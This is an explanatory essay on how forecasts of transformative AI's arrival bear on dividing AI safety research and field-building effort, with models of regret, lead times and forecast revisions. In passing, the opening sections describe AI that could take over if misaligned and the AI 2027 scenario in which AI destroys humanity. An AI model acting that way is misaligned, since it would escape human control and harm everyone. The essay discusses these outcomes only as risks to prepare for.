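# Costs of acting on wrong AI timeline forecasts when allocating research effort

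## How timeline forecasts shape the allocation of research effort

AI safety is research and policy work to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Researchers, funders and training programmes in AI safety decide what to work on partly by when they expect transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. A new doctoral programme will not produce graduates in time if transformative AI is two years away. But if it is twenty years away, people who skip a doctorate to run experiments on this year's models may be making the less valuable choice.

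In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, suggests that the threshold might be when AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (that is, if its goals differed from the ones its makers intended), when it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or when it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. These could happen years apart, and each is hard to pin down. Ord accepts the vagueness because he wants the term to mark a deadline. Most plans need to produce results before AI gets that far, and events are likely to disrupt the ones that mature later.

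A *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date at which transformative AI arrives. People often compress it into its median year, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not. Allocating effort as though transformative AI will come sooner than it does is a *too-short error*, and allocating effort as though it will come later than it does is a *too-long error*. For example, a funder who plans for 2028 and turns down a proposal for a new research institute makes a too-short error if transformative AI arrives in 2040. A funder who plans for 2040 and pays for the institute makes a too-long error if transformative AI arrives in 2028, while the institute is still hiring. Both definitions compare the plan with what happened, so a careful person with a good forecast can still make either error.

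### Lead times

The date matters because kinds of work differ in *lead time*, the time between starting work and its having an effect. Direct work (research or policy work on the problem itself) is often quicker than field-building (recruiting, training, funding and organising future researchers), but not always. An experiment on an existing model can take only weeks, but foundational research is also direct work, and Ord lists it among the things that produce benefits only after a number of years, along with doctorates, major career changes, founding an organisation and rising through the ranks of a government.

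Forecasting is among the quicker kinds of research. The AI Futures Project tentatively plans to revise its forecasts every quarter (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Its best-known work, *AI 2027*, took longer. Work on the first draft of this scenario, in which AI automates AI research and, in one ending, then destroys humanity, began in January 2024, and the scenario was published in April 2025 (AI Futures Project, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, 2026).

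| Work | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Revising an existing forecast | about 3 months, as planned | AI Futures Project |
| A detailed scenario (*AI 2027*) | 15 months from first draft to publication | AI Futures Project |
| A doctorate | several years | Forethought |
| A book | about 5 years from planning to real impact | Forethought |
| A new field (AI governance) | about 10 years to hundreds of practitioners | Forethought |

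These periods do not all start and end at the same stage of a project. The 15 months for *AI 2027* run only to publication, though the effect followed quickly. JD Vance, the US vice-president, referred to the scenario in an interview in May 2025, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian report that draws on The Guardian. The ten years for AI governance start when Ord first met Allan Dafoe, who was then trying to found the field. Ord also takes his examples from projects that worked, leaving out books that nobody read and fields that never formed, so the figures show only how long successful projects took to have an effect.

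Apart from lead time, the date transformative AI arrives affects how relevant earlier work will still be. If it arrives in 2028, Ord expects roughly the same US president, leading companies and main technologies as now. By 2035, all of these could have changed. Large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote. Research designed for a current model, or a policy proposal designed for the current administration, therefore loses value the later transformative AI arrives, even if the work is finished in time.

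### How wide the forecasts are

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who led *AI 2027*, is known for short timelines. He forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to Ord's Forethought essay, Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most likely single year but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord converts this to a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later.

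Ord's own distribution has a similar shape but is broader, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded on 2 July, he kept the median at 2038 and said he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

These two forecasts can change what a person should do. Ord considers writing another book. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within the five years a book needs, so the book keeps about 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have had. On Kokotajlo's distribution the chance of arrival within five years is somewhere between 50% and 63%, so the same book keeps between 37% and 50%. Now suppose that the book, if it came out in time, would be worth one and a half times as much as the best quick alternative, and that a late book is worth nothing. On Ord's numbers the book wins, at 1.2 to 1. On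 Kokotajlo's it loses, at no better than 0.75 to 1. A book worth three times the alternative would win on both. (Kokotajlo's threshold is a little lower than Ord's, so this overstates their disagreement somewhat.)

Forecasters who share a model can still disagree widely. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. They differed much more on the year by which they were 90% confident it would arrive, which was 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2050 for Halstead and 2070 for Lifland.

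Forecasts from larger groups are also wide, and they use different thresholds. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, asks when the first "general AI system" will appear, and its criteria include passing a long adversarial Turing test. A July 2026 copy of its question list shows a median of November 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. Another reading of the same list gives October 2032, so the median is precise to within a couple of years at best. Grace and colleagues, whose surveys Ord describes in the Forethought essay, asked thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 when unaided machines would outperform human workers at every task, and at lower cost. The combined forecasts had 80% intervals ranging from years to centuries, and the timelines shortened by about 30% between the two surveys.

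These medians differ partly because the forecasters were answering different questions, but that can't explain all of the difference. In January 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland, who work together, had medians four years apart for the same milestone.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that its forecasting group will from then on assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. The group's earlier supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but in practice the forecasters had not thought much about the point, and some had explicitly assumed that there would be none. Someone deciding whether to start a doctorate needs the date at which AI will arrive with slowdowns included, which is later than the published date by an amount the group has not specified.

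### How fast the forecasts move

The table below gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's published history.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
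| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Both men moved their forecasts several years later during 2025. In the HotNews.ro report, Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, says many people had lengthened their timelines over the past year as they noticed how uneven AI performance is. The median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) also moved, from April 2030 in February 2025 to July 2032 by August.

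Then the direction reversed. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the April 2026 update, and to November 2027 in August. In November 2026 came a much bigger jump. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. For AI that beats top experts across the board, the milestone in the table, they gave a 35–65% chance of arrival before 2028. (Metaculus may or may not have followed. The two readings from July 2026 leave open whether its median had come most of the way back or had not moved at all.)

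A student who started a four-year doctorate in January 2025 would finish in January 2029. On Kokotajlo's forecasts, that date looked too late at the start, was almost two years ahead of his median a year later, and looked too late again by November 2026, when the student was less than halfway through.

Much of the movement in both directions comes from uncertainty about how much AI speeds up AI research before it can do all of it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the group's April model, in significant part because the group now expected a smaller speed-up. The November 2026 revision rests mainly on a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps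 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues read this as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, far more than they had expected.

### Bad forecasts, bad luck and bad allocations

A forecast can be reasonable even if transformative AI arrives early or has not arrived by the expected date, though people tend to conclude that the forecast was wrong. It may have been, but it is also possible that one of the forecast's less likely outcomes occurred, or that people built a poor plan on a sound forecast.

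Coverage of *AI 2027* shows how a forecast's mode (the most likely year) and median get mixed up. In January 2026, several newspapers reported that its authors had pushed their prediction back from 2027 to the 2030s. The AI Futures Project objected that the newspapers had compared an old mode with a new median. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Both medians had since moved later, but by less than the headlines implied, and neither man had ever been confident in 2027.

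A badly made forecast is flawed no matter when transformative AI arrives, and critics can find its flaws without waiting for the outcome. Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025 partly because the group had corrected mistakes in its model. Until August 2026, the model also left out the time a company needs to retrain its AI systems after a software improvement, so it overstated the chance of a very fast acceleration.

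A mistaken forecast is different from bad luck. Ord gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years. If it doesn't arrive by then, his forecast has done fine, since he thought that outcome four times as likely as the alternative. If it arrives in year four, that alone doesn't show he made a mistake, because things with a 20% chance should happen about one time in five. A forecaster who makes hundreds of such predictions can check whether the right share come true. Transformative AI arrives only once, so forecasters can't check their dates this way and have to test themselves on intermediate quantities such as the speed of AI progress.

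The AI Futures Project has just had a test of that kind. In August 2026 the most aggressive of its authors' model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they inferred in November. (They had reported feeling somewhat more confident in August, because three methods of forecasting agreed.) Was this bad luck or a bad model? Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone had been 90% sure the model was sound, and that a better model would have given the observed speed-up a 30% chance. By Bayes' rule the probability that the model was sound falls to

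$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.04}{0.9 \times 0.04 + 0.1 \times 0.30} \approx 0.55.$$

One surprise of this size makes a bad model a serious possibility but doesn't establish it. The measurement is also uncertain. METR would not be surprised by a true rate of progress anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and at the low end the model's error would be much smaller. Lifland and colleagues lean towards thinking the model is at fault. They list several possible faults but say they could not reach strong conclusions about which one was responsible.

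An allocation can go wrong even when the forecast behind it is good. Kokotajlo's distribution puts a 35% chance on top-expert AI arriving in the next presidential term, which makes that term the most likely one. A community that planned only for that term would have no plan for the other 65%. Ord compares officials who make this kind of mistake to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as if it won't erupt, because the experts also find a quiet year credible. Leaving the town unprepared is a mistake even if the volcano stays quiet.

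In the interview with Wiblin, Ord accepts that one person may bet on a particular horizon. He thinks the mistake is to treat that horizon as certain while everyone else makes the same bet. A funder would have made this mistake by treating Kokotajlo's January 2025 median of 2027 as a fixed date and cancelling every grant that would produce results later. Because 2027 was a median, the forecast put half the probability after the cutoff.

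## A model of what a timeline error costs

Suppose a funder cancels every grant that would produce its benefits after 2027, and transformative AI arrives in 2035. The loss from this mistake depends on what the cancelled work would have achieved and on how much work other people do on the same problems before 2035. Ord asked in 2014 when a given piece of work is worth most. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) gave part of the answer as a formula comparing work that is useful if AI comes soon with work that is useful if it comes later.

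### When work is worth most

Ord's essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, published by the Global Priorities Project, covers every risk that could destroy humanity's future and uses AI as its main example. Of its five considerations, only *nearsightedness* favours waiting. People can't see distant problems clearly, so they often work on the wrong thing, and they would know more if they started later. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then learn that a different part of AI mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation was the better route.

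The remaining considerations favour starting early:

- *Course setting* is working out whether a movement is heading in the right direction, and turning it if it isn't. The sooner it turns, the less effort goes to waste.
- *Self-improvement* covers degrees, training, political influence and better-run organisations. These keep paying off for years, so people get more out of them by having them sooner.
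- *Growth* is using labour to get more labour later, by raising money or recruiting people. Ord thinks an hour of early movement-building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Growth slows once the most interested people have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.
- *Serial depth* is the number of steps that must happen one after another. Builders can't start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are, and some research may be similar. Ord was least sure of this one, since the business examples he knew of called for a head start of a couple of years at most.

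These effects could be large. Ord found it quite plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, and that labour spent on growth or course setting could produce ten times as much value, though both figures are guesses.

How much each consideration matters depends on when AI arrives. A degree finished in 2018 gives 22 years of use if AI arrives in 2040, but only two if it arrives in 2020. Nearsightedness also matters less when AI is close, because people can already see much of what the problem will look like. Ord used survey medians of 2040 and 2050 for roughly human-level AI, and given those dates he favoured course setting, self-improvement and growth over specialist research for the next decade.

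Cotton-Barratt pointed out that uncertainty about the date changes this. If AI might come early, slow preparations might come too late to help. Less obviously, only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives in five years, while many people, including some who haven't been born yet, will have the chance to prepare for AI that arrives in fifty.

### The value of one more unit of work

Cotton-Barratt considers two safety problems. S is the problem people face if roughly human-level artificial general intelligence arrives within 20 years of his writing, by about 2035. L is the problem they face if it arrives in the following 50 years. He leaves out later dates because current work probably matters less for them. The two problems may call for different work. He suggested, in reply to a reader of *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, the post that announced his paper, that work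 on S might include designing ways to contain an AI or studying the kinds of AI system most likely to reach that level first.

To compare the two, he needs to know how the chance of solving a problem rises with effort. His answer comes from an earlier piece, the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. Assume that a problem takes some fixed amount of effort to solve, and that nobody knows the amount even to the nearest order of magnitude. It could be anywhere between x and y, and each doubling within that range is equally likely to contain it. If total effort reaches z, the chance that this is enough is

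$$\frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

For example, say the problem needs between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years. Each doubling of effort then adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, so going from 10 to 20 researcher-years helps as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000. One extra researcher-year adds about 0.14 percentage points if the total is 100, but only 0.014 if the total is 1,000. In general, the marginal value of effort is proportional to 1/z, where z is the total effort.

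This gives the value of an extra unit of work on problem X, up to a constant:

$$v(X) = p(X) \times \frac{n(X)}{r(X)}$$

- v(X) is the expected value of the extra unit, which comes from its chance of averting an existential catastrophe.
- p(X) is the probability that people will face X.
- n(X) is how relevant a unit of work done now is to X, compared with work done when AI is nearly here. This is Ord's nearsightedness expressed as a number.
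- r(X) is the total effort, weighted by relevance, that X will receive before people need a solution, if X is the problem they face.

A problem with a small r(X) is *neglected*: it will receive little total effort before the deadline. The fraction n(X)/r(X) is the *leverage* of the work, meaning how much good a unit does if that timeline turns out to be the true one. Dividing the value for S by the value for L gives

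$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

The constant that drops out reflects how wide the range of possible difficulties is. Cotton-Barratt thinks this constant makes little difference, because even if one problem's difficulty spanned six orders of magnitude and the other's only three, the ratio would change by a factor of two.

He then asked researchers at his institute for estimates. The last row of the table is for a variant of the model in which present work attracts future work, and h(X) is the effort people have already put into X.

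| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | eight, ranging from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, v(S)/v(L) = 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. So an extra unit of work on the early problem is worth about three times as much as one on the late problem, even though AI is more than four times as likely to come late. The main reason is the factor of 10 for neglectedness. If the late problem got only three times as much total work as the early one, an extra unit would be worth about the same on either.

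### When present work attracts future work

The formula assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later, which Cotton-Barratt doesn't believe. Early researchers train students and persuade funders. He therefore takes the opposite extreme in his growth model, where the total work on each problem grows exponentially from the work already done. If someone adds 1% to the work done so far, the total stays 1% higher from then on.

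With logarithmic returns, 1% more effort raises the chance of success by the same amount whether the total is 100 researcher-years or 10,000. So it makes no difference how long the work has been growing when AI arrives. What matters is how large today's extra unit is compared with the work done so far, and the formula becomes

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{h(L)}{h(S)}$$

The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the late problem about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one. Cotton-Barratt thinks this model favours late work too much, because effort in it grows exponentially until the deadline and never levels off.

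He built the models to err in different directions and expects the truth to lie between them. He concludes that work on early arrival and work on late arrival have similar value, in that neither is better by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one often beats a typical opportunity in the other. He also thinks that work on late arrival is useful mainly for the further work it attracts, and that people should design it with that in mind. He takes the models as weak support for putting more effort into early arrival than people did in 2015.

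"Weak" seems right, because the estimates vary widely. In the model without growth, multiplying the lowest estimates together gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. No one researcher necessarily gave all the lowest or all the highest estimates, but Cotton-Barratt says that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion. The estimates also came from between five and eight colleagues at one institute, most of them without any discussion.

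There is a further problem with using 10 for neglectedness. As Cotton-Barratt notes, the correct quantity is the expected value of 1/r, and this can differ a lot from 1 divided by the expected r. Suppose the early problem will get 1 unit of effort, and the late problem is equally likely to get 2 units or 18. On average it gets 10. But the average of 1/2 and 1/18 is 0.28, which is the same as if the late problem were certain to get 3.6 units. The ratio of 3.3 then falls to 1.2. Extra work on the late problem is most useful in the worlds where few other people turn up, and those worlds count for more than the average suggests. (Uncertainty about the effort going to the early problem pushes the other way.)

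Cotton-Barratt thought better estimates were valuable in themselves, and a grant programme funded by Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy recommended $119,670 for a project to produce them. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, describes a plan to measure nearsightedness by checking how well people had predicted the solutions to past problems. She reports a workshop and some informal modelling but no new figures.

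The 2015 estimates are out of date. Cotton-Barratt's "soon" ends in about 2035, and Ord's current median is 2038, so someone who shares Ord's view would put p(S)/p(L) far above 0.22. The other ratios will have changed too. The formula is still useful because it separates when AI will arrive from how much help each scenario will get.

### What a wrong probability costs

Cotton-Barratt's formula gives the value of the next unit of work, but not the loss from dividing a whole budget wrongly. A useful measure of that loss is *regret*, the value lost by choosing a given allocation instead of the best one available. Here, the best allocation is the one a person would choose if they knew the true probabilities but not the actual date. That person has no regret even if the less likely scenario occurs.

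The arithmetic below comes from no published source, and its numbers are only illustrative. Today's workers have one unit of effort. They give a share s to the early scenario, which has probability p, and the rest to the late scenario. If AI comes late, R further units of effort will have gone into the problem by then, whatever anyone does today. With logarithmic returns, the expected value is

$$V(s) = p \ln s + (1-p)\ln(1-s+R)$$

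Setting the derivative to zero gives p/s = (1−p)/(1−s+R). The best share is therefore

$$s^* = p(1+R)$$

or the whole unit, if p(1+R) is more than 1.

When R = 0, no later effort is coming, and the best share of effort for a scenario equals its probability. A scenario with a 20% chance should therefore get 20% of the effort. Someone who thinks the chance is 80% gives it 80% of the effort and has a regret of 0.83. The reverse mistake, treating a true 80% chance as 20%, leads to the same regret.

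A loss of 0.83 is equivalent to removing 56% of all the effort in both scenarios. It lowers the chance of success by 12 percentage points if the difficulty of each problem could lie anywhere within a factor of 1,000. Smaller mistakes do much less damage. Treating 20% as 30% causes a loss of only 0.026.

If R = 3, three quarters of the effort available for the late scenario will come from people who haven't started yet. The best share for the early scenario rises to 0.8, although its probability is still 20%. Someone who thinks the probability is 5% gives the early scenario a share of 0.2, for a loss of 0.140, or 2 percentage points of success on the same assumption about difficulty. Someone who overestimates the probability can at worst give the early scenario a share of 1, for a loss of 0.007, or 0.1 percentage points.

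| Later effort (R) | Believed probability (true value 0.2) | Share given to early scenario | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.140 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.832 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.140 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.007 |

The underestimate causes a loss of 0.140 with or without the later effort. The later effort makes the overestimate nearly harmless, because three units will go to the late scenario no matter how worried people are today.

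Nearsightedness strengthens this effect. If a unit of work done today on the late scenario is worth only a fraction n of a unit done later, the best share for the early scenario becomes p(1 + R/n). With R = 3 and n = 0.5, this is the same as having six units of later effort, and the early scenario should get everything.

But the asymmetry also depends on how likely the early scenario is. Suppose its true probability is 5%, with R still at 3, so that the best share is 0.2. Someone who overestimates the probability fourfold, at 20%, now loses 0.094. Someone who underestimates it fourfold, at 1.25%, loses only 0.033. Giving the early scenario everything costs 0.144. So it would be wrong to say that overestimating is always the safer mistake when more help is on its way. It is nearly free only if p(1+R) is close to 1 or higher. (An underestimate can still cost more than any overestimate if it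 is extreme enough, because the value falls without limit as s approaches zero.)

So far, regret has measured the loss from a wrong probability. For too-short and too-long errors, the loss is measured in hindsight, by comparing a plan with what actually happens. With R = 3, the worst too-short error is to give everything to the early scenario when AI arrives late. This loses ln(4/3), or 0.29, compared with giving everything to the late scenario. Giving the early scenario a share of 0.2 when AI arrives early is a too-long error, and it loses ln 5, or 1.61.

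All of this assumes that the later effort will come anyway. Suppose instead that it grows from what people seed now, as in Cotton-Barratt's growth model, so that each unit given to the late scenario today becomes k units by the time AI arrives. The value is then

$$p \ln s + (1-p)\ln\big(k(1-s)\big)$$

Since ln k is a constant, it doesn't affect the best share, which goes back to p. The asymmetry disappears, and treating 20% as 80% again produces a loss of 0.83, the same as the reverse error. This is true even if k is 4. Giving the late scenario everything then produces the same four units as before, but giving it nothing now leaves it with none.

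Much of the disagreement about which error is worse may therefore be a factual disagreement about later safety work. If governments and companies will put large amounts of work into safety once the danger is obvious, today's workers can concentrate on early arrival without losing much. They would lose more by doing so if that later work depends on researchers, organisations and ideas that someone has to start producing now.

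### The connection with gambling

The R = 0 case is the same as a well-known problem about betting on horses. Dinis, Unterberger and Lacoste (2020), in *Phase transitions in optimal betting strategies*, restate the solution that John Kelly of Bell Labs found in 1956. A gambler who bets all her money on every race makes it grow fastest in the long run by betting on each horse in proportion to its chance of winning. Any other bet b lowers her rate of growth by

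$$D(p\,\|\,b) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{b_i}$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 0.83 when the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8 and the corresponding bets are 0.8 and 0.2.

Kelly's gambler cares about the logarithm of her money because she bets on many races and reinvests her winnings each time. That reason doesn't apply to transformative AI, which arrives only once. Here the logarithm has to be justified by uncertainty about how hard the problem is.

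The choice of a logarithmic payoff matters a lot. Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister (2019), in *Gambling and Rényi Divergence*, work out the best bets for a family of payoffs in which a parameter β controls how quickly returns diminish. The logarithm is the limit as β approaches zero. If β is 1 or more, returns don't diminish at all, and the gambler should put everything on one horse. In the example with R = 0 and a 20% chance of early arrival, their result gives the following shares.

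| Returns to effort | Best share for the early scenario |
|---|---|
| Proportional to effort (β = 1) | 0% |
| Square root of effort (β = 0.5) | 6% |
| Logarithm of effort (β near 0) | 20% |
| Diminishing faster than the logarithm (β = −1) | 33% |

A community could know the probability exactly and still divide its effort badly because it was wrong about returns.

### Where the logarithm misleads

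Cotton-Barratt warns in his appendix that replacing the logarithm with another rate of diminishing returns could substantially change his conclusions. He argues for the logarithm from ignorance about a problem's difficulty, and applies it to problems so poorly understood that no tenfold range of difficulty has more than about a 30% chance of containing the true value. Even then, it is an approximation that holds only within the range where a solution is plausible.

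Cotton-Barratt also has some evidence that whole fields behave this way. In a later post on what he calls the law of logarithmic returns, he points to drug research, where spending has grown exponentially while the number of new drugs approved in the US has risen roughly in a straight line. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, though he acknowledges that there may be other reasons for it. The law should not hold at the very start of a field, where returns may be higher. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that counted first-rate contributors and found logarithmic behaviour in mature fields and square-root behaviour in new ones. If AI safety is still more like a new field, the table above suggests that a 20% chance of early arrival should get much less than 20% of the effort, at least if no later effort is coming. But it is unclear how well a count of contributors measures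 progress.

People who know something about a problem's structure can often find a better model than the logarithm. The essay *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of clearing rubbish from a garden, where each extra payment removes about the same amount until it is all gone. A comment on the essay describes a problem where early effort achieves almost nothing. When COVID-19 emerged, raising vaccine funding from $1 million to $2 million would not have given the world an appreciable chance of solving the problem, because nobody can distribute a vaccine to billions of people for that sum, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have.

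If preparing for early AI is like the vaccine, the logarithm makes small hedges look much better than they are. In the worked example, raising the early share from 0.01 to 0.02 is worth as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8. But if nothing useful happens below a share of 0.3, the first increase is worth nothing. The example also makes a share of zero infinitely bad, which can't be right because the chance of success can't fall below zero.

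Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, replace the logarithm with an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation does little at first, then a lot, then little again. In their model, a single funder chooses how much to spend each year on research and on influence over AI developers to maximise the probability that artificial general intelligence goes well. They compare the best schedule with one that spends 2% of the funder's capital per year on each. The table shows, to the nearest whole per cent, how much better the best schedule does, which measures the regret from spending at the 2% rate.

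| Median arrival | Success is easy | Success is of medium difficulty | Success is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 38% | 39% | 12% |
| 2040 | 18% | 15% | 6% |
| 2050 | 12% | 12% | 2% |

Slow spending does the most harm when timelines are short. It does less harm when success is hard, probably because the funder is then stuck on the flat bottom part of the curve, where spending at a better rate makes little difference. In some of these cases, the funder does best by saving for a late arrival, even though AI will probably come soon. This happens only when success is unlikely at first but much more likely after a few decades of preparation. With a logarithmic curve, the first units of effort are always the most valuable, so no scenario is worth giving up on. These percentages are rough. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he thought about each one for at least five minutes,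 and sometimes no longer.

Something similar can happen with labour. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes another spending model. In the comments, its author adapts the model to the choice between direct research and recruiting more researchers, but isn't sure the adaptation is correct. If the field has 1% of the labour it needs, recruitment gives a 20% return, and the median arrival date is 2050, the best plan is to only recruit until 2050. If AI arrived in 2040, nobody following that plan would have done any research.

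Cook and Corlouer expect their model's biggest weakness to be that it doesn't explicitly include research by outsiders, which R represents in the worked example. As a first approximation, they say, a funder can ignore outsiders who do little, and the funder's own schedule doesn't matter if outsiders do a lot. The worked example suggests an exception when outsiders do a lot but start late. They then help only if AI also comes late, and the funder's choices matter a great deal if AI comes early.

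## What is lost when AI arrives later than planned for: fields, training and slow research

Funders who expect transformative AI too soon pass over slow research. A funder who expects it in three years judges each proposal by what it will achieve in that time, and most slow projects lose to quicker options over so short a period, as Ord points out in his Forethought essay. If AI turns out to be ten years away, the funder can change its policy quickly, but a project with a seven-year lead time will still take seven years from when it starts.

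The loss grows if the expected date keeps receding. Suppose a funder believes every year from 2026 to 2041 that AI is three years away. Each year it reasonably decides not to start a five-year project, although there was time to finish three. Something like this happened on a small scale in 2025, when Kokotajlo's median forecast receded by about three years.

Ord nearly made this mistake himself. He wasn't sure he should write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too near. There turned out to be time, and he now counts the book among the best things he has done because people working on the biggest risks tell him it inspired them. He later decided it was too late to write another book. He still thinks it might be too late, but he also thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

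### How much value a slow project loses

Ord allows five years to plan a book, win a contract, write it, wait for the publisher, and then wait a year or more for it to have enough effect. The book has a 1 in 5 chance of coming too late, so it needs to be only 1.25 times as valuable as the best quick alternative. On his forecast, a ten-year project keeps a little more than half its value, so it needs to be almost twice as valuable.

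That would make many slow projects easy to defend, but in his essay Ord also gives direct work a bonus for being more neglected now than it will be later. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He doesn't quantify the bonus, but if it were a factor of two, the book would have to be 2.5 times as valuable as the quick alternative, or between 4 and 5.4 times as valuable on Kokotajlo's shorter forecast.

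Ord guesses that an option that takes five to ten years to produce results, if it is someone's best, will still be their best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. He reasons that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He has no data on this, and the reasoning probably fits one person's career better than a funder's budget. A funder with hundreds of applications is likely to have several of similar value near the top, and then even a modest discount for slow results ranks the slow ones lower.

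Even on Ord's guess, people should give up about half of these slow options. A three-year test is much harsher, because it gives no credit to a project that takes five years.

### Fields and organisations

Ord gives AI governance as an example of a field that took about ten years to grow. When he first met Allan Dafoe, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". Many governments now want help from people who work in the field.

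A three-year test would have missed nearly all of this. Suppose the field grew from one person to 300 over the ten years by doubling about every 15 months. After three years it would have had five or six people and done less than 2% of the decade's work.

The same curve shows why a funder can't easily make up for a late start with money. If Dafoe had started five years later and the field had grown at the same rate, it would have about 17 people today. To reach 300 in the five years since that later start, it would have had to double every seven months. Money can speed up growth, but newcomers need people to learn from, and very fast growth carries the risks Ord warned of in 2014.

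Organisations can grow in a similar way. As a graduate student, Ord realised how much good he could do by giving away much of his income over his career. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can to help others do the same, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Ord puts the effect at thousands of times what he would have achieved alone, though over the first three years he might have done about as well by just donating. Both examples are success stories, so the average new field or organisation will have multiplied its founders' efforts by much less.

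The totals don't suggest that short timelines have deprived AI safety field-building of people or money. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full-time in AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022, which is growth of about 40% a year. Technical research doubled from 300 to 600, and non-technical work grew from 100 to 500. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI", including non-profits, universities and individual researchers. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

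But these totals combine fast and slow work. A researcher who tests this month's model counts the same as one who is building a university department. Expecting AI too soon would mainly change the balance between fast and slow work, so the field could nearly triple in size while its slowest parts shrank.

### Doctorates, faculty posts and peer review

A computer science doctorate takes five or six years, according to Irpan (2021), a robotics researcher at Google. A student who starts in 2026 will finish in 2031 or 2032. If the graduate becomes a professor immediately, their first doctoral student will finish between 2036 and 2038.

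Short timelines therefore weaken the case for faculty posts more than the case for doctorates. On Ord's forecast, a student starting a five-year doctorate has about an 80% chance of finishing before transformative AI, but the professor's first student has only about an even chance. Doctoral students also produce research along the way, so a doctorate that AI interrupts in its fourth year still has some value, unlike an unfinished book.

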